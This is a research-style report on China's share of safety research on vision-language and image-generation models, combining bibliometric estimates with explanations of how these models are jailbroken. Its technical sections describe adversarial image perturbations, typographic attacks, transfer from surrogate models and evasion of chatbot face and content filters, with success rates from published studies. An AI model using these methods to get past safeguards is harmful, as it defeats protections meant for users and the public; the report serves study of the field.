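# China's part in safety research on vision-language and image-generation models

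## How models that read and make images are built and made safe

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An image-generation model makes an image, or in some cases a video, from a text description. Both can produce harmful output, such as instructions for a crime or a sexual picture of a real person. Since about 2023, researchers have published many papers on how people can get these models to produce such output and how developers can train them not to. Much of this research comes from Chinese institutions. Why it does, and how it has affected AI safety research elsewhere, are open questions, and answering them requires some knowledge of how the models work.

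### From a picture to an answer

A vision-language model usually has three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, treat the whole as a chain of functions, which in simplified form is:

answer = language model ( connector ( encoder ( image ) ), text )

The image encoder is a neural network that converts the picture into a series of vectors, long lists of numbers that describe the picture's contents. Developers usually start with an existing encoder such as CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures paired with captions, so its vectors already have some relation to words.

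A language model cannot use those vectors directly. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector in its own "embedding space". The connector maps the picture's vectors into the same space. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the mapped vectors serve as visual tokens alongside the text tokens. The language model then processes the whole sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

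*Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text* (Liu, Zhu, Lan and colleagues, 2024) lists three common connector designs. The simplest is a linear projection, a single matrix multiplication, as in the open research model LLaVA. Another uses a small set of trained query vectors to extract a summary of the picture. The third uses cross-attention, in which layers of the language model draw on picture features as they process text.

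### Why safety training on text can miss a picture

Safety training teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests while staying useful. Developers normally train the language model this way, using text, before they attach an image encoder. Unsafe examples that combine images and text are harder to collect than unsafe text. D'Incà and colleagues say that most vision-language models therefore inherit their tendency to refuse from the language model and get little safety training of their own.

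Those refusals can fail in several ways. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker must swap one token for another to alter it. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so a computer can calculate thousands of tiny changes, called an adversarial perturbation, that together shift the model's output while the picture looks almost the same to a person. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report an estimate by Qi and colleagues that such an attack takes about one-twelfth as much computing as the equivalent attack on text.

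Vision-language models can also read text in images. In a typographic image attack, the attacker puts a harmful request inside a picture as text, and a model that refuses the same request when it is typed may follow it.

Developers teach a language model to use visual tokens by training it further on conversations about images. This extra training can also weaken the model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests, even when no hostile image is involved. Liu, Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that text-only attacks succeeded more often on LLaVA than on the language models it was built from. In a second experiment they cite, training Meta's Llama 2 chat model on LLaVA's conversations made it less safe. Ye and colleagues add that developers commonly leave the image encoder unchanged during this stage, so it gets no safety training.

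Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, measured the resulting gap on current models. They took 972 paired samples from a public test set that states each request once as text and once as text with a picture. Across four models with public weights, the refusal rate for harmful requests was lower by an average of 31.61 (evidently percentage points) when the request included a picture. The rate fell from roughly 80% to below 50% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, and to below 5% for two LLaVA models. It also fell for closed models, by about 26 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and about 22 for Google's Gemini-3-Flash.

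Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to compare the two versions, and both rated at least 97% of pairs as having the same intent. GPT-5.4-mini also classed 83% to 98% of the unrefused answers as engaging at least in part with the harmful request. These results considerably weaken the objection that the version with a picture is simply vaguer, so that the model fails to detect the harm. However, both judges were also models under test, and a human panel would have been more independent.

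Are the refusals missing, then, or do they merely fail to trigger? Inside a language model, the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) differ on average between requests that the model refuses and requests that it accepts. D'Incà and colleagues compute this difference for each layer from text alone:

refusal direction = mean activation on refused requests − mean activation on accepted requests

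They then strengthened that component of the activations while three models described pictures. In most layers the models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so a signal learned from text carries over to pictures, though imperfectly. At one layer of Google's Gemma 3, the same intervention made the model reject 96.4% of safe inputs, and the activations for both safe and unsafe pictures lay towards refusal.

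Zhang and colleagues found the opposite shift in their four models, where most harmful requests with a picture landed on the accepting side of the boundary. When they moved activations across a boundary they had estimated from text, the models refused even harmless inputs. The two groups tested different models on different tasks, which may explain the opposite directions. Both agree that the refusal mechanism still works after an image encoder is added, and that pictures disturb the input to it. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety* (shortened title), a 2025 paper on the "modality gap", reports a related correlation. Models whose image and text embeddings lie farther apart answer harmful prompts unsafely more often. This gap appears in pretraining, when the model first learns to connect pictures with words.

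### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the image-generation models in this literature are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to pictures and teach a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until an image remains. A text encoder turns the user's text description into vectors, which the network uses at every step to estimate the noise. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) writes this estimate, slightly simplified here, as ε(z, e, t), where z is the noisy picture, e is the encoded description and t is the step number. Video models add a component that handles how the picture changes from frame to frame.

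Developers can add safety at several points. They can remove unwanted pictures from the training data or put a filter in front of the model to block harmful descriptions. They can also change the weights, as in concept erasure, which aims to leave the model unable to depict a chosen subject. After the model makes a picture, a classifier can check it and withhold it if necessary. If a developer publishes the weights, whoever runs the model can switch off the filter and the classifier; Zhang and colleagues make the same point about external safeguards on vision-language models. A plain diffusion model cannot decline in words, so the refusal training that chat models receive does not transfer to it directly. Some newer systems, such as GPT-4o and Emu3, both read and make images, so they have the safety problems of both kinds of model.

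### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is an input built to make a safety-trained model produce what it was trained to refuse. Liu, Cui and colleagues frame this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the input that makes the output as harmful as possible while keeping the input's own measured toxicity below a threshold. The threshold is there because filters would stop an openly harmful request. Image-generation models often lack safety training in the strict sense, but researchers use the same word for inputs that get past whatever safeguards those models have.

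The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge finds that the model complied:

attack success rate = requests complied with ÷ requests tested

The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. People are slow and expensive. A typical rule searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" and counts any answer without one as compliance. A model judge reads the answer and grades it.

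The method used to score answers can change the measured effect of adding an image, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher sends 100 harmful requests to a vision-language model, first as text and then with an image, and careful human readers find that 40 text answers and 65 image answers comply. A keyword rule also counts 5 text answers and 20 image answers that change the subject without apologising, which brings its totals to 45 and 85. A strict model judge misses 10 of the compliant text answers and 35 of the compliant image answers, perhaps because the image answers never repeat the request, so it counts 30 of each.

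| Judge (all figures invented) | Text only | With an image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Keyword rule | 45% | 85% | 40 points |
| Strict model judge | 30% | 30% | none |

The model gave the same 200 answers in every row, but depending on how the answers were judged, one researcher would report that images seriously weaken the model's safety and another that they make no difference. Using a single judge throughout does not fix this, since a judge may err more often on one kind of answer than on the other.

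An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the responses are scored. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight language models. Attacks that translated the request into a language with little training data had a mean success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a model judge with stricter instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of tries each attack got also made two attacks swap places in the ranking.

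Models used as judges also need checking. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the answers that people called harmful, but raised some false alarms. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. The choice of judge can also change which tested model ranks as safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku had a lower attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule was used to judge the answers (24% against 40%), but a higher one when ChatGPT was the judge (64% against 36%).

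All of these checks concern text attacks, but studies of vision-language models rely on the same kinds of judge. D'Incà and colleagues, for example, count refusals by matching stock phrases. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same judge, requests and number of attempts. The rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, so a useless model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

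### The text-only starting point

In 2022 and 2023, the best-known safety work on language models concerned text chat. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and jailbreaks soon spread on social media. Developers first trained models on examples of good answers, then on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and the chat model learned to produce answers that scored well on that prediction. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, consisted mostly of written requests, and researchers soon automated it with programs that searched for strings of text that broke a model's refusals. Liu, Cui and colleagues say research on image jailbreaks grew out of this work. Attacks through images appeared in 2023, but in 2024 Liu, Zhu and colleagues wrote that research on the safety of vision-language models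 was still at an early stage compared with work on text, and that nobody yet knew what difficulties preference training would meet in these models.

### What 安全 covers

Chinese safety research is hard to count because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, points out that it can refer to extreme risks from advanced AI, the cybersecurity of AI models, or "content security", which includes the control of politically sensitive material.

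China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes Chinese standards, in force from November 2025, that list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". The standards also require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every type of content that a service generates. The article is openly critical and argues that Western observers mistake such rules for agreement with their own idea of AI safety. In July 2024, however, the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight of AI 安全 alongside biosecurity and disaster relief, and Sheehan concludes that the term did not refer there to the content of generative AI.

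A broader definition of AI safety brings more computer-vision and content-moderation work into a count of Chinese safety papers. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, covers the robustness of advanced models to adversarial attack. It excludes the cybersecurity of model weights, data security, and research on smaller models, even where that research bears on safety. The survey therefore includes a Tsinghua University study of image attacks on the chatbots Bard and GPT-4V. It would exclude a paper on perturbations that fool a small traffic-sign classifier and one on a detector for banned political pictures, though a Chinese author could reasonably file all three under 人工智能安全, "AI safety/security".

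### Two disputes

The reason for China's output of image-safety research is disputed. It may simply reflect the country's very large computer-vision community. If so, Chinese-affiliated papers (those with at least one author at an institution in China) should make up about the same share of image-safety research as of computer vision generally. The rival explanation is that the output results from content rules, companies with image products to protect, and incentives to publish quickly. In that case, the Chinese-affiliated share should be larger in image safety than in computer vision generally, or the papers should concentrate on the harms that regulators and companies care about.

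The other dispute is over how much work on images changed safety research. It may have widened an agenda built around text-only chat models by leading others to test for a problem, or train against it, earlier or more than they otherwise would have. Or it may have run alongside similar work elsewhere and changed little. The technical evidence can be read either way. If a picture only gets past refusals that a model learned from text, existing methods from text research may fix much of the problem, but a laboratory that tests only with text will never see the failure.

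## How large the Chinese share is

The claim that Chinese institutions are prominent in safety research on vision-language and image-generation models ("image safety") can mean that they write a large share of the world's papers on the subject, or that the subject makes up a large share of China's own safety research. Suppose researchers worldwide had published 1,000 image-safety papers, 400 of them Chinese-affiliated, and Chinese institutions had published 6,000 safety papers of all kinds. Chinese institutions would then have written 40% of the world's image-safety papers, but image safety would be less than 7% of Chinese safety research. The dispute over why Chinese groups write so much of this work is about their share of the world's papers.

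### Shares by subject

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, sorts English-language research papers by topic and country. Under the rule in ETO's *Documentation*, a paper counts for a country if at least one author lists an organisation there. A paper by one author in Texas and one in Tokyo therefore counts once for the United States and once for Japan. For each topic, ETO also gives figures for highly cited papers, which are the 10% most cited among those published in the same year.

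| Subject, 2019–2024 | China, all papers | US, all papers | China, highly cited | US, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 25% | 14% | 33% | 24% |
| Computer vision | 35% | 11% | 44% | 20% |
| Language processing | 18% | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| AI safety | 12% | 21% | 16% | 30% |

ETO counts 201,008 Chinese-affiliated papers and 62,601 American ones in computer vision. In AI safety, it counts fewer Chinese-affiliated papers (6,772) than American ones (11,829). In language processing, China has the larger share of all papers, but the United States has the larger share of the highly cited ones.

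Chinese safety papers are also cited often, though less than American ones. Chinese-affiliated safety papers average 35.5 citations and American ones 48.1, a proportionally smaller gap than in computer vision (25.2 against 45.6). Tsinghua University has 145 highly cited safety papers, more than any other organisation. Carnegie Mellon University is second with 126, although its highly cited papers average more than twice as many citations as Tsinghua's.

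### The specialisation index

China publishes so many AI papers that a large share of any one subject may reflect size alone. The specialisation index corrects for this:

specialisation index = share of the papers in one subject ÷ share of the papers in the wider field

China's index in computer vision is 35% ÷ 25% = 1.40, so its institutions publish 40% more on vision than expected from their share of AI research. The table below gives the same calculation for the other subjects. The columns for highly cited papers divide by each country's share of highly cited AI papers instead.

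| Subject | China | US | China, highly cited | US, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.40 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Language processing | 0.72 | 1.07 | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| AI safety | 0.48 | 1.50 | 0.48 | 1.25 |

Chinese institutions therefore publish about half as much on AI safety as their size predicts. ETO rounds its shares to whole percentages, so the true ratio of 12% to 25% could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.51. The raw counts also show this gap. About 1.5% of Chinese AI papers concern safety, compared with 4.5% of American ones, while about 44% of Chinese AI papers concern computer vision, compared with 24% of American ones.

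These figures are averages over a period in which Chinese safety research grew quickly. Between 2019 and 2024, the yearly number of Chinese-affiliated safety papers rose by 365%, compared with 66% for American safety papers and 119% for Chinese AI papers overall. Over the full period, China published 57% as many safety papers as the United States. If output in both countries had risen in a straight line, the figure for 2024 alone would be about 75%. This rough calculation suggests that the 12% share understates China's position at the end of the period.

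### Limits of the figures

ETO covers only papers with an English title or abstract, and Chinese policies have made it hard for ETO to obtain Chinese-language publication data. ETO warns in its documentation against drawing definitive conclusions about China's total research output from these numbers. The omission lowers China's share in every subject. It would also distort the specialisation index if Chinese researchers publish safety work in Chinese more often than other AI work. That is conceivable for work on content rules, whose main readers are domestic companies and regulators.

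ETO uses a machine-learning model to decide which papers concern safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an article on an earlier edition of the data, describes the definition as "very broad", covering safety, security and related concerns, and warns that the model produces some false positives. Since the definition includes security, as the Chinese term 安全 does, China's low index can't be explained by a narrow Western definition that excludes Chinese security research.

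Missing affiliations also lower every country's share, because ETO includes papers with no usable information about their authors' organisations in the world total. The ten leading countries' shares add up to 78% in computer vision but only 57% in safety, even though some papers count for two or more countries. Smaller countries account for part of the remainder, but safety papers may lack affiliations more often. If so, the safety index is too low for every country.

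Comparing China with the United States avoids most of this problem, because the comparison doesn't use the world total. For every American paper there are 3.2 Chinese-affiliated papers in computer vision, 1.8 in AI as a whole, 1.2 in ETO's language-processing figures and 0.57 in safety. The order of the subjects stays the same, and it could change only if one country's papers lacked affiliations much more often than the other's.

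In ETO's earlier edition, which covers 2018 to 2023, the United States has 30% of safety papers and China 12%. ETO probably changed its records or its classifier before the newer edition, so the fall in the American share to 21% does not show a real decline. Thirty per cent of the earlier edition's roughly 45,000 papers is about 13,500. The newer edition has only 11,829 American papers, although its window starts and ends a year later and American output was growing. In both editions, China ranks second in safety and has a smaller share there than in AI generally.

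### From safety in general to image safety

ETO does not separate AI safety research on images from research on text. Its figures still limit what the Chinese share of image safety research could be, because the two claims at the start of this section are mathematically related.

Call the number of safety papers in the world *T*. Chinese institutions write 0.12*T* of them. If a fraction *c* of Chinese safety papers concern image safety, Chinese institutions write 0.12*cT* image-safety papers. If a fraction *w* of the world's safety papers concern image safety, the world total is *wT*. Dividing one by the other gives:

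China's share of image safety = 12% × (*c* ÷ *w*)

So the answer depends on how much more Chinese safety researchers concentrate on images than safety researchers in general do.

| Concentration on images relative to the world (*c* ÷ *w*) | Implied Chinese share of image safety |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12% |
| 1.4 | 17% |
| 2.0 | 24% |
| 2.9 | 35% |

If Chinese safety research leaned towards images as much as Chinese AI research leans towards computer vision, which is 1.4 times the world average, China's share of image safety research would be only 17%. For that share to reach the 35% that China has in computer vision, its safety researchers would have to concentrate on images almost three times as much as the world average. For example, if 10% of the world's safety papers were about images, 29% of Chinese ones would have to be.

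This is possible, but not for every value of *w*. If image safety made up 40% of safety research worldwide, China's share of it could not exceed 30%, even if every Chinese safety paper were about images. Among highly cited papers, China's share of safety research is 16%. The same method puts its share of highly cited image safety research at 21% if Chinese safety research leans towards images as much as the country's highly cited AI research leans towards vision.

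The calculation has two weaknesses. It uses the average for 2019 to 2024, but most research on vision-language models dates from 2023 or later, when the Chinese share of safety papers was probably higher. It also counts only papers that ETO's model classifies as safety research. It would miss a paper on concept erasure that the model classifies only as computer vision, and if Chinese groups write many such papers, their true share is larger. A range from the high teens to the mid-thirties is therefore a reasonable working estimate, with no strong reason to favour any point within it.

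### Counting image-safety papers directly

Counting papers directly would be a better way to estimate the Chinese share than inferring it from broader subjects. But a count requires the authors' affiliations, and published lists of papers tend to include only titles.

*Safety at Scale* (2025) surveys research on attacks and defences for large models. It searched by keyword for each type of model and threat, excluded papers that were not technical or not about safety, and sorted the remaining 390 by the kind of model studied. The table below is this report's own count of the reference numbers in the survey's classification. It totals 395, slightly more than the survey's stated 390.

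| Kind of model | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 134 | 34% |
| Diffusion models | 111 | 28% |
| Vision models that classify or outline objects | 57 | 14% |
| Models that match pictures with text, such as CLIP | 41 | 10% |
| Vision-language models | 36 | 9% |
| Agents | 16 | 4% |

Vision-language models and diffusion models together account for 147 papers, or 37%. Adding the models that classify pictures or match them with text raises the total to 245, or 62%. The proportion would be lower in ETO's data, which also cover related concerns beyond attacks and defences. The count includes researchers from all countries, so it does not show China's share.

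*Awesome-Jailbreak-against-Multimodal-Generative-Models*, a running list that accompanies the survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues, is recent and concentrates on models that handle more than text. It gives each paper's title, date and venue, and often a link to its code, but no affiliations. A few code accounts identify a research group, such as Tsinghua's Conversational AI group, but many give only a person's name or nickname.

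Even a careful person could miscount from this list, because it includes attacks on audio models, which do not belong in a count of image safety papers, and lists *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* twice, once as a workshop paper and once as a conference paper. A sound count would remove the audio papers and the duplicate, read the authors' addresses in each remaining paper, and publish the result paper by paper so that others could check it.

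The measured share also depends on which list of papers is counted. Ye and colleagues, most of whom work at Wuhan University, maintain a public collection of papers on vision-language safety in addition to the survey described in the previous section. Researchers tend to know the work of nearby groups best, so a collection compiled in China may contain more Chinese papers than a neutral sample would. One year's proceedings of a large conference would avoid that bias because reviewers choose the papers. But proceedings leave out preprints, which researchers post online before any conference or journal accepts them. The running list of jailbreak papers records most of its 2025 entries as preprints.

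### Who counts as Chinese

Any count by country also needs a rule for papers written across borders. The survey by Ye and colleagues is a simple example. Four of its six authors give an address at Wuhan University and one at the University of Science and Technology of China. The last author works at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Four reasonable rules give four different results:

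| Rule | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| One full count for each country | 1 | 1 |
| One count divided equally among authors | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| First author's country only | 1 | 0 |
| Last author's country only | 0 | 1 |

The last-author rule makes sense because the people listed last on a computer-science paper often lead the research group. Concordia AI, for example, identified the main Chinese safety groups from each paper's last two or three authors. ETO uses the full count for each country, as does this report's definition of a Chinese-affiliated paper.

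Singapore is not among ETO's ten leading countries for safety papers overall, but it ranks seventh for highly cited ones, with 165. Nanyang Technological University alone has 75. Papers like the one by Ye and colleagues count toward both countries' totals, so adding the Chinese and Singaporean shares together would count some work twice.

The Chinese total also depends on how a count treats Hong Kong. *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's 2024 report, includes work on a mathematically interpretable network led by Ma Yi, a professor at the University of Hong Kong. A count that keeps Hong Kong separate would exclude this work unless a co-author worked on the mainland. The same report includes a study of deepfake detection by a team with members at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. That campus is on the mainland, so the study counts as Chinese-affiliated. ETO uses "country"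 for some territories that are not sovereign states, so combining its figures with another count requires checking how each treats Hong Kong.

Company research is also hard to assign to a country. Concordia AI lists the Responsible AI team of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, among its 11 key Chinese safety groups. One of the team's papers, on making language models forget selected material, appeared on a list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. But Concordia left ByteDance off its map of the groups' locations because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work. Whether the team's papers count as Chinese or American therefore depends on whether they are classified by the company's nationality or by where the researchers work. Microsoft Research Asia, also on Concordia's list, is the reverse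 case, since it belongs to an American company but has its main office in Beijing.

Chinese-trained researchers at Western universities probably affect the Chinese share more than any of these cases, but a count by affiliation does not identify them. A paper that a Tsinghua graduate writes at a university in California counts for the United States alone. If she writes it with her former supervisor in Beijing, it counts for both countries. People who remark on the number of Chinese names on papers about image jailbreaks are usually describing a larger group than Chinese-affiliated authors, and that group's funding, employers and legal obligations may have nothing to do with China.

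The counting rule can also change how strong particular universities appear. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a widely shared ranking of institutions at a large AI conference. The ranking gave every institution a full count for each paper on which it appeared, so one paper with authors at five Chinese universities would have added five entries, whereas ETO would add one to China's national total. When the ranking's compiler, Lopushanskyy, counted only first authors, Tsinghua still came first, with 174 papers, followed by Zhejiang University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. At that conference, at least, the leading Chinese universities' positions did not depend on minor roles in other people's papers.

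### How much of Chinese safety research concerns images

Concordia AI's 2024 report draws on a database of papers released between April 2023 and May 2024 to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. The database mainly covers large models and AI models used in science. Concordia counted an average of 6 papers a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six, or about 130 in all. ETO's figures average more than 1,100 Chinese-affiliated safety papers a year. Most of the difference must come from ETO's broader definition.

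Alignment was the most common research direction in Concordia's database. Concordia uses the term for work on controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society. Other directions include robustness, which covers attacks; evaluation of dangerous abilities; and "systemic safety", which covers deepfake detection, watermarking and misuse in science. Research on how models work internally was comparatively rare.

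These categories group papers by aim, not by type of model. An image attack falls under robustness, a deepfake detector under systemic safety, and a method that trains a vision-language model to refuse could fall under alignment. The large share for alignment therefore does not prove that there was little image research.

The studies that Concordia describes individually are more revealing. By this reference's count, 2 of the 24, or about 8%, are about images. One is the Tsinghua study of image attacks on chatbots, written with the company RealAI. The other is the study of deepfake detection already mentioned, which used language models as detectors. The descriptions of the remaining 22 concern language models, agents built on them, scientific misuse or the internal structure of models, and mention no safety problem specific to images.

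Concordia chose these studies because it found them notable, so they are not a random sample. It also excluded smaller models, which ruled out work on small image classifiers, and its report does not single out any study of how to stop a diffusion model from making harmful pictures. In *Safety at Scale*, by contrast, diffusion models are the second-largest category. Concordia's selection makes images look like a minor concern of Chinese safety researchers, while a list of attacks and defences may make them look like a central one, but both impressions depend on what the compilers chose to include. For the large general-purpose models that Concordia covered, the evidence up to May 2024 suggests that Chinese researchers worked mostly on language.

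A group's name is also a poor guide to the kind of model it studies. Concordia added Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab to its list of key groups in 2024, but the lab work it describes is about how language models represent beliefs. The Tsinghua group behind the image attacks on chatbots also developed a test of whether systems of cooperating agents could resist jailbreaks. Counting every safety paper from a vision lab as image-safety research would therefore inflate the total.

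The balance may have changed since. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026, more than two years after the period in which alignment came first. A single institution can also shift the balance. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. The laboratory's featured work in the 2024 report was two sets of safety test questions for language models and a study of whether the models' safety training still held when requests were written as computer code.

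## The view that computer-vision strength explains the share

On one account, China's share of image-safety research follows from the size of its computer-vision community, part of which already studied how to fool image classifiers. When chatbots began to accept pictures in 2023, those researchers applied their existing methods to these new models. If this is right, the image-safety papers should come from the same people, use the same techniques and appear in the same places as the earlier work on classifiers.

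China's lead in computer vision existed by 2019, so neither vision-language chatbots nor the rules that followed them can have created it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that runs ETO, sorted English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 for *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*. Researchers at Chinese institutions had written more than a third of the computer-vision papers, close to their share in ETO's later figures.

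### How an adversarial perturbation works

Research on adversarial perturbations began with image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a category. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) traces the idea to two papers, by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015. In the first, a classifier confidently labelled pictures of a school bus and a dog as ostriches after changes too small for a person to see.

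The method turns training upside down. In training, a computer adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss:

choose δ to make L( f(x + δ), y ) as large as possible, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, δ the change to it, f the network, y the correct label and L the loss. The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. Each colour value in a picture normally runs from 0 to 255, and a common limit in this research is 8.

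Trying out changes at random would take forever, but the attacker doesn't have to. The calculation that trains the network also gives the gradient, which tells how steeply the loss rises with each value in the picture. For small changes,

change in loss ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where each g is one of those slopes. The sum is largest when every value moves as far as the limit allows, in whichever direction raises the loss.

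Such small changes matter because their effects add up across a picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that, with values on a scale from 0 to 1, the slope of the loss for each one is only 0.001 in size. Changing every value by 8/255 in its harmful direction would raise the loss by about 4.7. With the usual loss for classifiers, that would cut the network's confidence in the right answer from 90% to less than 1%. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the loss by about 0.01, because most of its effects cancel out. Real networks are less regular, so attackers recalculate the gradient several times along the way, but the principle is the same.

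An attacker can compute a gradient for text too, but a small move away from one token's vector usually ends at a point that matches no token, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens. For a request of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million possible single swaps and about 475 billion double ones, and a reader would notice many of them. Programs can search these swaps, but doing so takes more computing, which explains the roughly twelvefold difference that Qi and colleagues estimated.

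The method works on any model with a quantity to maximise and an unbroken chain of calculations from the pixels to that quantity, so it applies to vision-language models as well as classifiers. An attacker can replace the classifier's loss with the probability that the model writes a chosen sentence. The attacker can also target the image encoder alone, altering the picture until its vectors resemble those of a different picture. The language model then answers as if it had received that other picture.

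Outsiders can't calculate a gradient for a closed model such as GPT-4V, but they can compute the perturbation on public models, known as surrogates, and try it on the closed one. How often this works is disputed. But researchers had studied this kind of transfer between image classifiers for years before 2023, and a group at Tsinghua University had published several papers on it.

### Two studies from 2023

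Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, attacked six models with public weights as if those weights were unavailable. The attacker could change each colour value in the picture by at most 8 and could not change the text. For each ordinary photograph, the researchers picked an unrelated sentence at random and tried to make the model's answer match it in meaning. In one demonstration, a model correctly described a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado, but described the altered version as a drawing of a sports car.

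The researchers first computed a perturbation on surrogate models, then refined it by sending the tested model many slightly different versions and estimating a gradient from its answers. The scores below measure how similar the model's answer is to the chosen sentence. The unaltered picture is unrelated to that sentence, so its score is the baseline.

| Model | Unaltered picture | Surrogates only | Surrogates and repeated queries |
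|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

These are similarity scores, not attack success rates, so 0.846 does not mean that 85% of attempts worked. Attacks transferred from surrogate models worked well on the two smallest models but had almost no effect on LLaVA and Img2Prompt. Attacks that used repeated queries affected all six models. The researchers graded the answers with the same kind of text encoders that guided the attack, which may have inflated the scores. Computing a perturbation on a surrogate took less than a second per picture. Zhao and colleagues concluded that attacks through pictures can run automatically, while attacks through text may need a person to write and revise the prompts.

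In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), from Tsinghua and RealAI, applied the method to commercial chatbots. They took 100 pictures from a 2017 contest on attacking image classifiers, changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and asked each chatbot to describe the results. They counted an attack as successful only when the chatbot misidentified the main object, as when Bard mistook a panda's face for a woman's.

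| Chatbot | Wrong object, unaltered picture | Wrong object, altered picture | Refused altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 4% | 86% | 0% |

The paper ranks Bard as the most robust of the four. Its lead over Bing Chat is only four pictures in a hundred, which could be chance, but the gap widens when refused pictures are excluded, with attacks succeeding 23% of the time against Bard and 37% against Bing Chat. All these systems have long since been retired. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, and still uses the attack method from the Bard study for comparison.

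One result in the Bard study directly supports the vision account. The 22% came from an attack on image encoders alone, while an attack computed through whole vision-language models reached only 10%. Dong and colleagues suggest that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do, so a perturbation made for one encoder is more likely to work on another. If so, the weakness comes from the encoder, the part that vision researchers understand best.

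But both studies mostly measured whether a model would misdescribe a picture, as researchers had always done with classifiers. They did not measure whether the model would answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Dong and colleagues came closer to that in the Bard study when they attacked two of the chatbot's safeguards, a filter for faces and one for violent or sexual pictures. They say that attackers can easily evade both, but their own attacks on the face filter succeeded only 4% and 8% of the time on two sets of photographs, rising to 7% and 38% when they doubled the permitted change to the photographs.

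### The people who made the move

The Tsinghua group is the best-documented case of continuity. Yinpeng Dong, Hang Su and Jun Zhu, three authors of the Bard study, wrote at least four papers between 2018 and 2021 on attacks that transfer between models or work without access to a model's weights. Two appeared at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Tianyu Pang, who shares first authorship of the other 2023 study, co-wrote all four. Zhao and colleagues cite two of the four for the idea of combining surrogate models with repeated queries, which accounted for most of the success against Img2Prompt and LLaVA. Xiao Yang of Tsinghua is an author of both 2023 studies. Su and Zhu had also helped build the multimodal model UniDiffuser, one of the six tested.

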